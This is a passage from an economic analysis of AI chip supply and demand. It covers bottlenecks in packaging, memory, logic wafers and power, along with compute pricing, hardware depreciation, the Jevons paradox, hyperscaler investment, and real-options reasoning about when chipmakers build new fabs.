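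$$N \approx \min_i \left(\frac{C_i}{a_i}\right)$$

where $C_i$ is the capacity of stage $i$ and $a_i$ is the amount of it that one chip requires. The table gives an illustration with invented figures for one quarter.

| Stage | Capacity | One chip needs | Chips possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 30,000 wafers | 1/30 of a wafer | 900,000 |
| Memory | 6.4 million stacks | 8 stacks | 800,000 |
| Packaging | 40,000 wafers | 1/15 of a wafer | 600,000 |
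| Power | 1,500 megawatts | 1.5 kilowatts | 1,000,000 |

Packaging limits output to 600,000 chips. If TSMC doubled its production of logic wafers, output would still be 600,000, and the extra dies would go into storage. Doubling packaging would raise output to 800,000, where memory would become the limit. To double output to 1.2 million, the industry would have to double packaging and expand memory by half, logic by a third and power by a fifth. A small increase can therefore come within a year, as soon as new packaging lines open, but a large one has to wait for new fabs.

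In this example, buyers would pay nothing for another logic wafer but a great deal for another packaging wafer, which would give them 15 more chips. A stage's share of cost is a poor guide to whether it limits production. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63 percent of what the leading designers spent on chip components in late 2025, packaging 15 percent, and logic dies only 13 or 14 percent. A shortage of logic dies would still stop production of the whole chip.

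Output is close to the minimum, but not exactly equal to it, because companies can make some substitutions. A designer can put less memory on each chip or send some packaging to Intel. Owners can also keep old hardware running, as Meta decided to do in some of its older data centres when it could not get new servers fast enough.

### How the limiting stage has moved

CNAS identifies packaging as the limit in 2023, power as the most common limit in 2024 and 2025, and chip production as the limit in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) instead identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory later in 2025. Epoch AI looked only at the parts of the chip, whereas CNAS also considered the data centre.

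What limits expansion also depends on the company. A company with finished buildings waits for chips, while one with chips on order may be waiting for a grid connection. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, but OpenAI executives said in early 2026 that their limit had moved from power to chips. A company that expects to run short of power also orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

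The packaging shortage eased because TSMC expanded capacity quickly. Epoch AI, citing industry analysts, puts CoWoS capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, nearly a fivefold increase. By March 2026, SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) described packaging as "tight but easing" and logic wafers and memory as the main shortages.

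Yet in July TSMC's chief executive called CoWoS packaging capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September packaging was still in short supply, as were TSMC's two most advanced types of wafer, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. TSMC was also considering raising its CoWoS prices by 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

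These reports conflict less than they seem to. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC has no reason to build more packaging capacity than its wafer supply can fill. When a manufacturer plans this way, its production stages reach their limits at about the same time, so expanding only one adds very little output.

### Taking capacity from phones

AI chip production grew much faster than factory capacity because AI companies took over capacity that had served other customers. How long this can continue depends on what share of each input AI already uses.

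Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. It inferred the number of chips of each model from company revenues, multiplied it by the silicon, memory and packaging in each chip, and compared the totals with estimates of world supply. For logic, it estimated supply by dividing TSMC's revenue from advanced wafers by an estimated price per wafer.

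Most of these inputs are themselves estimates, and Epoch AI's May 2026 figures differ slightly. Epoch AI puts the four designers' share of logic at about 11 percent in both 2024 and 2025, and their share of packaging at 80 to 85 percent after TSMC expanded packaging capacity. The four used nearly all of the HBM in the second half of 2025.

If AI uses a share $s$ of an input, taking the rest multiplies AI's supply by $1/s$. AI companies used 12 percent of logic wafers, so they could in principle get more than eight times as many without any new fab. They used 90 percent of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so they could get only 11 percent more. This is why packaging and memory held back production in 2025 while logic did not, even though TSMC's advanced lines were busy. AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but they were already buying nearly all the HBM.

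In April 2025, Dean estimated in *Compute Forecast* that AI had used at most 3 percent of TSMC's two most advanced families of wafers in 2023. Even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would use no more than about 40 percent by 2027, so Dean thought logic wafers very unlikely to limit production within three years. Annual doubling fits well so far, taking the share from 3 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2025.

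The forecast failed because it treated the two families' capacity as one pool. In 2026 the main AI chips all moved to the newer family, known as 3-nanometre or N3, which Apple and other phone and computer companies were already using. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, including the networking chips and ordinary processors in AI servers, which Epoch AI left out. On those estimates, taking every remaining N3 wafer would increase AI's supply by about two-thirds in 2026 but only 16 percent in 2027.

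Phone makers struggle to keep their share of N3 wafers because AI chipmakers can outbid them. Epoch AI estimates that an N3 wafer sells for about $20,000, and figures in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* imply that each wafer yields around six of Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Even if a Rubin sold for just $30,000, the price of an H100, paying twice as much for the wafer would add only about a tenth to the chip's price. TSMC still reserves some capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, because it worries that AI demand may not last.

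The gains from shifting wafers to AI are also modest now. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to AI would allow about 700,000 more Rubin chips, if buyers could also find the memory and packaging for them.

Memory makers can switch production too, but at a worse rate, because HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory. If sales of phones and other consumer devices fell by 25 percent, the freed DRAM would equal nearly 80 percent of 2026 demand for HBM, but the same wafers would produce only enough HBM to meet about a quarter of that demand. The shortage has also made ordinary DRAM so expensive that it earns memory makers about as much as HBM does, or more, so AI companies must now offer higher prices to get them to switch at all.

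Once AI chips use all of an input, the supply available to them can grow only as fast as total production of that input. According to Epoch AI, world output of 3- to 5-nanometre wafers rose by about half between 2024 and 2025, but part of the increase came from filling idle lines. TSMC's N3 lines went from about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 to around 100 percent by the end of the year, a gain that can't be repeated. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, written by someone in the industry, estimates that advanced chip capacity normally grows by about 14 percent a year. Dean expected the number of AI chips, adjusted for size, to grow by only about 25 percent a year once wafers became the limit, down from 65 percent.

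*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) described a similar sequence by order size. An order of around 100,000 chips would take months to years to fill, because Nvidia would have to negotiate for a larger share of TSMC's existing capacity. Ten million chips would take three to five years, because TSMC would need new fabs. A billion would take years more, because the world would need to train many more engineers and technicians.

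The middle step turned out to be too pessimistic. In 2025, two years after the essay appeared, chipmakers sold the equivalent of about 13 million H100s. Reassignment went further than the essay allowed for, and each new chip had the computing power of several older ones.

### Are skilled workers the limit?

Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt (2025), in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, examined what could limit chip manufacturing over the next decade and identified human capital as the bottleneck. They concluded that this makes manufacturing capacity alone unlikely to raise the world's cumulative compute capacity above 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP by 2034. They thought this made some early scenarios for transformative AI less likely, but that manufacturing could still plausibly expand significantly.

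If this ceiling of 10<sup>36</sup> refers to all the operations that AI chips could have performed by the end of 2034, a rough calculation puts it far above the recent trend. The chips running at the end of 2025 could perform about 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations in a year. To reach the ceiling, the compute stock would have to grow more than fivefold every year for nine years. At the recent pace of 2.6-fold a year, the total would be about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup>, some 350 times lower. On this reading, a shortage of workers would rule out an explosion in chip production but would allow the recent trend to continue.

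Labour can be a tighter limit in some places. A 2026 study reported by The Edge Singapore projected that the American chip industry would be short of up to 157,000 skilled workers by 2030. This could delay the fabs that TSMC, Samsung and others plan to build in the United States. Only about 3 percent of engineering students enter the industry, and most choose better-paid work in software.

That last detail suggests that higher pay would help. If wages were a quarter of the cost of making a logic die, doubling every wage in the fab would raise the cost of the die by 25 percent and the total cost of the chip's components by only about 3 percent. But higher pay can't immediately create experienced workers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that fabs often have more trouble finding and keeping workers with job-specific skills than finding people with degrees. Workers learn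 these skills in a fab, so an industry that doubles in size has to spread its experienced staff more thinly while new recruits learn.

### What higher prices can loosen

High prices have already loosened several of these limits. TSMC has postponed maintenance and moved some production steps to other fabs to get more N3 wafers from its existing lines. Its customers have turned to outside packaging companies. According to Epoch AI, large buyers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the EUV machines to equip them. Patel thinks American data centres can get enough electricity by buying from many kinds of generator, since a developer willing to pay more does not have to wait for the cheapest source.

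None of these measures provides a new cleanroom this year. CNAS notes that long contracts tie up much of the capacity for both logic and memory, so for a time buyers cannot get more at any price. Customers have already booked TSMC's newest 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, and they booked all of a planned Arizona fab before construction began. A higher price can pay for new fabs, more lithography machines and training for the people who run them, but until those are ready, it mostly determines who gets the chips.

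The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that limits on chip production are significant but unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030, if investment continues. Part of its reasoning is that a single AI company may hold 10 to 40 percent of the world's data-centre AI chips, so a leading developer can keep growing for a while by taking a larger share. Growth in total compute could therefore slow well before growth in the largest training runs does.

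## What determines how much compute AI companies buy?

AI companies buy compute to do work that customers will pay for, such as reading scans for hospitals or fixing bugs for software firms. Economists call this *derived demand*. The amount of compute that companies buy depends on what its output is worth, what human workers would charge for the same work, and what the compute costs. AI companies also have to order chips before customers order the work, so their purchases depend on what they expect to sell.

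### When a task is worth automating

Suppose a person takes $L$ hours to do a task at an hourly wage of $w$. An AI system needs $a$ units of compute for the same task, at a rental price of $p$ each, and someone then spends $h$ hours checking the result. A firm saves money by automating the task if

$$p\,a + w\,h < w\,L, \qquad \text{or} \qquad a < \frac{w\,(L-h)}{p}$$

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the cutoff. As in Esposito and Zhang's model, it rises when compute gets cheaper, so firms automate more tasks.

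For example, a task might take a worker an hour at a wage of $40, while checking an AI's work on it takes 15 minutes. The checking costs $10, so the firm automates the task if the compute costs less than $30. If the task needs $45 of compute, people keep doing it until the price of compute falls by more than a third.

The cost of checking AI's work can matter more than the cost of compute. If checking takes 55 minutes, AI is worth using only if the compute costs less than $3.33, and if checking takes the full hour, even free compute isn't worth using. Where firms already use AI, compute may be a small part of the cost. If a task takes $2 of compute and $10 of checking, halving the price of compute lowers its total cost by only 8 percent. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which discusses the use of AI to evaluate work, likewise predicts that cheaper AI will have little effect on use where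 review and integration make up most of the cost.

Customers usually pay for AI by the token, so they benefit from cheaper compute only if AI companies pass on the savings. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) found that, in 2024, sellers of two open models appeared to charge less than twice what it cost to rent the chips. Prices probably follow compute costs less closely for closed models, which only their developers can license. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with similar test scores.

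Developers also buy compute to train new models, and competition forces them to keep doing so. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between AI models. The typical leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96 percent within a year, mostly to newer models from rivals. The market grew about twelvefold in that year, so the revenue of models still on sale hardly changed, but a developer that stopped training would miss nearly all of that growth. Large companies with long contracts probably switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers.

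### What a year of compute costs

An AI company's cost of using a chip for one year, called the *user cost*, is what it would lose by buying the chip today and selling it a year later. This differs from the purchase price because the chip can be used for years.

Let $P$ be the purchase price and $r$ the interest rate. After a year, the owner has paid $P(1+r)$, including interest. Physical wear has removed a fraction $d$ of the chip's capacity. Equivalent new hardware has also become cheaper by a fraction $g$, and nobody will pay more for a used chip than for a new one that does the same work. The chip therefore sells for $P(1-d)(1-g)$, and the user cost is

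$$U = P(1+r) - P(1-d)(1-g) \approx P\,(r + d + g)$$

For a $30,000 chip with annual rates of 10 percent for interest, 10 percent for wear and 25 percent for the fall in hardware prices, the user cost is about $13,500 a year. To cover it, the chip has to earn about $1.54 for every hour of the year, after electricity and other running costs. (The exact formula gives a user cost of $12,750, because the price fall applies only to the capacity that is left.)

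Expected technical progress therefore raises the cost of owning compute now, even though it makes compute cheaper later. If buyers expect equivalent hardware to become 40 percent cheaper over the year instead of 25 percent, the user cost rises by a third to $18,000, and some of them will wait. An expected shortage has the opposite effect. If buyers expect hardware prices to rise by 10 percent, the user cost is $3,000, which gives them a reason to buy early.

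### How fast AI hardware loses value

Very little of the loss comes from chips breaking. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli 2026) cites records from a research computing centre that replaced only 0.36 percent of its A100 chips and 0.82 percent of its H100s per year, though these rates are based on just six failed cards. An often-quoted failure rate of 9 percent comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, but it counts interruptions, including memory errors, most of which need only a restart. The 10 percent for wear in the example is therefore high. With 1 percent, the user cost would be $10,800.

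Resale prices reflect both wear and obsolescence. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) collected eBay prices for two older Nvidia chips. By March 2026, the A100, released in 2020, had lost 84.2 percent of its value, and the V100, released in 2018, had lost 99.4 percent. These losses average about 27 percent a year over the A100's life and 48 percent a year over the V100's.

These figures depend heavily on the marketplace. The A100 in that comparison sold for $1,900, but Hashrate Index, a company blog, found commercial sellers listing refurbished A100s at around $7,800. At that price, the chip would have lost only about 7 percent of its value a year. Asking prices overstate what sellers receive, and the cheapest online listings may include untested parts, so the true figure is probably in between.

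In their accounts, large technology firms write off servers over five or six years, or 17 to 20 percent of the purchase price a year. The investor Michael Burry says this is too slow and will understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, found the firms' assumptions reasonable. According to Zeoli, cloud companies have kept some chips in service for seven to nine years. But Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that keeping a chip in service doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment is profitable. The write-off period has no direct effect on user cost. Writing off a $40,000 chip over eight years instead of four halves the reported yearly expense but doesn't change what the chip costs or earns.

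An old chip's value also depends on whether electricity or new chips are scarce. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that a data centre short of electricity may do better to replace working chips, because newer ones earn several times as much from the same power. If new chips are scarce, owners have good reason to keep old ones running, and rental prices for older chips did rise in 2026. A model with a fixed depreciation rate, such as the roughly 30 percent in *GATE*, leaves out this effect. A faster supply response would make existing chips lose value sooner and so raise the user cost of buying more.

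### Do better algorithms reduce the demand for chips?

A better algorithm does the same task with less compute, which by itself reduces demand for chips. It also makes AI services cheaper, so customers buy more of them. Let $S$ be the quantity of AI services and $a$ the compute that each unit requires, so that total compute is $X = aS$. If the price of a service is proportional to the cost of its compute, $pa$, and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of demand for AI services, then

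$$S = D\,(p\,a)^{-\varepsilon}, \qquad X = D\,p^{-\varepsilon}\,a^{1-\varepsilon}$$

where $D$ is the strength of demand. Lowering $a$ raises total compute use if $\varepsilon$ is greater than one and reduces it if $\varepsilon$ is less than one. Economists call the first case the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal.

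The table shows what happens when an algorithm halves the compute needed per task. The middle column assumes that buyers can get any amount of compute at the old price, and the last column assumes that the stock of compute can't change.

| Elasticity of demand for AI services | Change in compute use at a fixed price | Change in the price of compute with a fixed stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −29% | −50% |
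| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | +41% | +26% |

Human checking makes the paradox less likely. If compute is half the cost of an automated task, halving the compute it needs lowers the full cost by a quarter. For small improvements, total compute use then rises only if the elasticity of demand with respect to the full cost is above 2.

Researchers have few good estimates of this elasticity. Demirer and colleagues compared daily sales of the same open model by different sellers on OpenRouter. Their estimate was 0.55 before they allowed for differences in quality between models, but that figure is biased because better models both cost more and attract more customers. The estimate rose to 1.08 when they compared sellers of the same model, and to 1.11 when they also allowed for lasting differences between sellers. But a customer who moves to a cheaper seller adds nothing to total demand, so the elasticity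 for the whole market must be lower. Demirer and colleagues concluded that the Jevons paradox probably doesn't hold in the short run, though it might over several years, as firms find new uses for AI.

The closest older evidence comes from cloud computing, for which *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collected several estimates of price elasticity. Other researchers have to assume a value. In *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) were guided by studies of internet services in choosing three elasticities to try in a model of American energy use.

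| Market | Price elasticity of demand | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Early Amazon cloud computing, 2013 | 1.2 | Estimated |
| Cloud computing, two newer studies | 0.63–0.94; about 0.5 | Estimated |
| One AI model, different sellers, 2025 | 1.11 | Estimated |
| AI computing in an energy model | 0.2, 0.7 or 1.2 | Assumed |

In 2026, OpenAI came close to running an experiment on how price affects demand when it cut the prices of two new models on OpenRouter by 60 and 90 percent for most of a 19-day period. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of these models rose 5.6-fold and 13.8-fold, while use of a third model, launched the same day and kept at full price, rose by only 11 percent. The increases for the two discounted models imply elasticities of roughly 1.9 and 1.1. However, about three quarters of their gain in market share came from other companies, so most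 of the extra use may not have been new demand for AI.

Market totals have the opposite problem, because they include changes in demand unrelated to price. Fortune (2026) reported figures from the consultancy Bain showing that token costs halved during 2025 while the number of tokens used grew by 450 percent. If lower prices had caused all of this growth, the elasticity would be about 2.5. But AI models also became able to do longer and harder tasks, which use more tokens, so $D$ in the formula rose while $a$ fell.

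In more recent data, the response of spending to lower prices looks weaker. Data from the payments company Ramp, reported by Fortune (2026), show that the price American businesses paid per million tokens fell by 41 percent between March and September 2026. Yet the top 1 percent of spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August. Part of the price fall came from customers choosing cheaper models, so this isn't a clean test of how spending responds to price, but it does show that lower prices don't always bring higher spending.

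The short-run elasticity for the whole market is therefore probably below one, and the long-run value is unknown. Even a modest saving could lower or raise compute use, depending on the elasticity. OpenAI reported that engineering work helped cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20 percent. If it passed the full saving on to customers and all of it came from using less compute, the compute it needed would fall by 11 percent with an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 2 percent with an elasticity of 1.1.

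For training, the savings have been much larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates that algorithmic progress reduced the compute needed to train a model of a given ability 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Developers still bought far more compute, because they were competing to stay ahead and used the savings to train better models.

### Buying before the revenue arrives

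An AI company orders chips and data centres months or years before they earn anything, so it must compare the user cost with expected earnings. Suppose a chip costs $13,500 a year to own and will earn $20,000 a year if demand is strong or $5,000 if it is weak. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the chip's expected earnings are $12,500 and the company doesn't buy it. If the chance of strong demand rises to 60 percent, expected earnings rise to $14,000 and the company buys. Orders can therefore jump when expected demand rises, even if current sales stay the same.

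Combined capital investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put the total at $755 billion for 2026, based mostly on the companies' forecasts, and estimated $1,090 billion for 2027. The 2026 figure equals about 2.4 percent of American output, although some of the spending is abroad. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of output in the late 1990s.

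This spending could pay off quickly if current conditions last. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga calculated in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (January 2026) that, at then-current prices and rates of use, new data centres could soon add about as much to American output as the investment in them had. They also warned that future demand was uncertain and that owners would soon have to replace the equipment.

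Wachter and Wachter instead ask what the companies must believe for this spending to make sense. In their model, the AI sector's output depends on its productivity $z$ and its capital $K$:

$$Y = z^{2/3}K^{1/3}$$

Firms add capital until the last dollar of it earns its user cost. With a required return of 15 percent and depreciation of 25 percent, that means

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{z}{K}\right)^{2/3} = 0.15 + 0.25$$

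On a $30,000 chip, this user cost would be $12,000 a year. As long as the user cost doesn't change, firms keep the ratio of productivity to capital, $z/K$, constant, so a firm that wants twice as much capital must believe that productivity has doubled.

To estimate how much capital the firms want, Wachter and Wachter treat the $155 billion of 2022 as replacement of worn-out equipment. At 25 percent depreciation, this implies a capital stock of $620 billion. Investment from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion, which has to pay for the expansion and for four years of replacement. If $F$ is the factor by which productivity and desired capital rise, then

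$$2452 = 620\,\big[(F - 1) + 0.25 + 3 \times 0.25\,F\big]$$

and $F$ is about 2.7. Any smaller increase in productivity would make the investment unprofitable.

For the years up to 2030, they add two possible further productivity jumps of the same size, each with a 50 percent probability.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | GDP added by AI by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
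| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Only the factor of 2.7 comes from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose 50 percent because it represents the greatest uncertainty, so the two larger outcomes depend mainly on that choice.

The factor changes fairly little under other assumptions about depreciation. It is about 2.3 with a six-year equipment life and 3.0 with a loss of 35 percent a year. It depends on the 2027 estimate, which accounts for 44 percent of the spending and which no company had confirmed in formal guidance. If investment in 2027 only matched that of 2026, the factor would be 2.4.

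A more basic objection is that investment reflects what managers expect, and they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could reflect a bubble, like the one in the late 1990s, when telecommunications firms laid far more optical fibre than customers needed. Companies may also overinvest even if they are right about the technology. If each one expects to win most of the same market, their combined spending will exceed what the market can support. In either case, demand for chips really is high for now, but it could collapse once revenue disappoints. Cautious managers or firms with monopoly power could instead invest less than their expectations about the technology justify.

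The calculation also assumes that firms can buy any amount of capital at a constant price. If chip shortages kept firms from buying as much as they wanted, their investment understates their expectations. If shortages raised chip prices, part of the extra spending went to higher prices rather than more compute. For the years after 2028, Wachter and Wachter assume that firms close a third of the gap between actual and desired capital each year. They consider delays in chip manufacturing and power supply to be of first-order importance but leave open how to model them.

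## When do chipmakers invest in new capacity?

A chipmaker that builds a fab has to look further ahead than the AI companies that buy its chips. An AI company with too many chips can rent them out, and it will have to replace them within several years anyway. A chipmaker with too many fabs can't easily sell them, because the slump that left them idle will have hurt its rivals too. Economists call an investment *irreversible* when the investor can't recover the money, which is then *sunk*. A new fab also takes at least two years to start producing, so today's chip price matters to its owner only as a clue to later prices. Even a severe shortage may therefore not lead to a new fab.

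### The value of waiting

The standard account of this problem is *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), a textbook by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. It covers investments where the investor can't fully recover the cost, the returns are uncertain, and the investor can choose when to invest. Dixit and Pindyck show that the usual rule of investing whenever expected earnings exceed the cost is wrong for such investments, because a firm that invests today gives up the chance to see what happens and stay out if the news is bad. That chance is worth money, like a financial option, which gives its holder the right but not the obligation to buy something later at a set price.

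Their simplest example is a widget factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building today brings an expected gain of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen brings an expected gain of $773 in today's money, so the firm should wait even though building today looks profitable.

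A firm benefits from waiting a year to invest only if it might learn something in that time. Otherwise, waiting merely delays its profits.

### A $20 billion fab

The following figures are an illustration. A fab costs $20 billion and takes two years to build. It then earns $8 billion a year for five years if demand is high, or $2 billion a year if demand is low. The chipmaker discounts future money at 10 percent a year. On the day construction starts, the present values of those earnings, in billions of dollars, are

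$$V_H = \frac{8}{1.1^3} + \dots + \frac{8}{1.1^7} \approx 25.1, \qquad V_L \approx 6.3$$

If $p$ is the probability of high demand, the expected gain from building now is

$$B = 25.1\,p + 6.3\,(1-p) - 20$$

This is positive if $p$ is above about 73 percent, so building beats never building from that point on.

Now let demand become clear within a year. A chipmaker that waits will build only if demand is high, and will then gain $5.1 billion, one year later than it could have. The expected gain from waiting is

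$$W = \frac{p\,(25.1 - 20)}{1.1} \approx 4.6\,p$$

Building now beats waiting only if $p$ is above about 97 percent.

| Chance of high demand | Gain from building now | Gain from waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$4.3bn | $2.3bn |
| 73% | $0 | $3.4bn |
| 80% | $1.3bn | $3.7bn |
| 90% | $3.2bn | $4.1bn |
| 97% | $4.5bn | $4.5bn |
| 100% | $5.1bn | $4.6bn |

A chipmaker that is 90 percent sure demand will be high expects to make $3.2 billion by building now, but it still does better to wait.

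The example overstates the usual value of waiting, because one year rarely settles the question. If the year gave only partial information, the threshold would lie between 73 and 97 percent.

### What brings a fab forward

The next table changes one thing at a time in the example. The guarantees and the prepayment are available only if construction starts now.

| Change to the example | Chance of high demand needed to build now |
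|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| High demand brings in $16bn a year instead of $8bn | 83% |
| Customers guarantee earnings of at least $5bn a year | 90% |
| Customers guarantee earnings of at least $6bn a year | 72% |
| Customers prepay $5bn | 79% |
| Waiting costs the chipmaker one of the five good years | 77% |
| Waiting costs the chipmaker its customers altogether | 73% |

Raising a chipmaker's earnings in a slump from $2 billion to $6 billion gives it more reason to build now than doubling its profits in a boom. A chipmaker that waits still collects most of the boom profits later, and it waits to avoid building before a slump. Very high chip prices may therefore be a weaker incentive to build than a modest promise about what customers will pay if the boom ends.

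Such a promise is usually a long-term contract in which customers pay for a minimum quantity whether or not they take it. With a prepayment, customers put money down when construction starts. In the table, they get the money back through a discount of $1 billion a year if demand is high and lose it if demand is low.

These contracts move the risk to the customers, who may be willing to bear it. Raising a fab's annual earnings from $2 billion to $6 billion in a slump would cost them $4 billion a year. That is about half a percent of what the five largest American technology investors are expected to spend in 2026, and a shortage of chips can leave much more expensive buildings idle. But the chipmaker would need the guarantees most if demand for AI collapsed, and then some customers would be unable to pay and others would ask for new terms.

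A customer's promise to buy chips doesn't change a chipmaker's investment calculation if the customer can break it without penalty. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI announced letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix, aimed at production of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. A memory maker learns from such a letter what the customer hopes to buy, but earns nothing extra from it if the customer changes its mind.

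Fear of losing customers makes a chipmaker more willing to build, even without a contract. Waiting is worth less if a rival can serve those customers in the meantime. In the extreme case, waiting is worth nothing, and the threshold for investing falls back to 73 percent, the point at which building becomes better than never building.

A chipmaker can also build in stages. If the building accounts for $4 billion of the $20 billion and the machines for the other $16 billion, the chipmaker can put up the building now and buy the machines only if demand turns out to be high. This example assumes that it can order the machines a year later without delaying production. Building in stages is better than waiting when the chance of high demand exceeds about 68 percent, and it is always better than committing the full $20 billion at the start. If that chance is 80 percent, the expected gain is $4.4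 billion, compared with $3.7 billion from waiting. But this works only if machines are available at short notice. When toolmakers have sold their output years ahead, a chipmaker must order machines before it knows whether it will need them.

### From shortage to glut

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott put construction delays at the centre of a model of the whole economy in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1982). In their model, a project takes four quarters to finish and uses a quarter of its budget in each. Let $s_{j,t}$ be the projects that are $j$ quarters from completion at date $t$. Capital $K$ and investment spending $I$ then follow

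$$K_{t+1} = (1-\delta)K_t + s_{1,t}, \qquad I_t = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(s_{1,t} + s_{2,t} + s_{3,t} + s_{4,t})$$

where $\delta$ is the rate at which capital wears out. Firms can choose only how many projects to start, $s_{4,t}$. Earlier decisions have already fixed the capital stock for the next three quarters, along with most of the current quarter's spending. For fabs the delay is several times longer, so a chipmaker's spending this year says a good deal about what it believed two years ago.

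Delay alone does not cause gluts. The firms in Kydland and Prescott's model know how many projects are under way and take them into account. Gluts come from mistakes, and the simplest mistake is to expect today's price to last. If every chipmaker makes it, and new capacity arrives after two years, then

$$x_{t+2} = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,x_t$$

where $x$ is the gap between the log of the price and its normal level, $\eta$ is the elasticity of capacity with respect to the price two years earlier, and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of demand. With $\eta$ at 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ at 1, a price 40 percent above normal leads to one 15 percent below normal two years later, and then to one 9 percent above. If $\eta$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, each swing is bigger than the last. Economists call this a cobweb cycle, after the shape it makes on a supply-and-demand diagram.

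Chip orders can overstate demand if several customers order chips to win the same business, or if customers order more than they need because they expect to receive only part of their order. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that he believed what each customer told him about its demand, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore makes its own, lower estimate.

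Overbuilding costs a chipmaker less when demand is growing fast. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei forecast that revenue from AI accelerators (chips designed for AI) would grow 55 to 60 percent a year from 2024 to 2029. If demand for wafers grew that fast, it would catch up with capacity that was 50 percent too large in less than a year. At 10 percent a year, catching up would take more than four years. The worst case for a chipmaker is therefore that growth stops suddenly just as the fabs it started during the boom begin production.

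Memory makers cut investment after the pandemic boom in computers and phones ended in 2022. One company's DRAM is a near substitute for another's, so a glut lowers prices for all of them. Micron's revenue fell from $30.8 billion in one fiscal year to $15.5 billion in the next, which did not cover its production costs. Micron cut its investment from about $12 billion to about $7 billion, and SK Hynix announced that it would cut its own by more than half.

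They made these cuts just as the AI boom was starting. A memory fab begun in 2023 could have been producing by 2026, when memory was among the scarcest parts of an AI chip. By July 2026 Wei was joking that he envied a memory company that kept 86 percent of its revenue after production costs. The episode is better evidence for the danger of sunk costs than for the cobweb model, since a fall in demand did at least as much damage as overbuilding. It also shows why a memory maker might doubt that an 86 percent margin will last.

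### TSMC's decisions, 2023–2026

TSMC makes chips to order and starts working with customers at least two to three years before production, so it knows more about future demand than memory makers do. Even so, it was slow to expand when the AI boom began. It spent $167 billion on new capacity and equipment in the five years to 2025, $101 billion of it in the last three, which implies an average of about $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022. In 2023 and 2024, the first two years of the boom, it spent only about $30 billion a year.

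| | Capital spending | Sales | Spending as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $29.8bn | $90bn | 33% |
| 2025 | $40.9bn | $122bn | 34% |
| 2026, January forecast | $52–56bn | about $159bn | 33–35% |
| 2026, July forecast | $60–64bn | about $172bn | 35–37% |
| 2026, October forecast | $60–64bn | about $176bn | 34–36% |

The 2026 sales figures are TSMC's 2025 sales scaled up by its growth forecasts. Capital spending more than doubled in two years but stayed at about the same share of sales, so TSMC did not invest as if demand would grow much faster than its sales.

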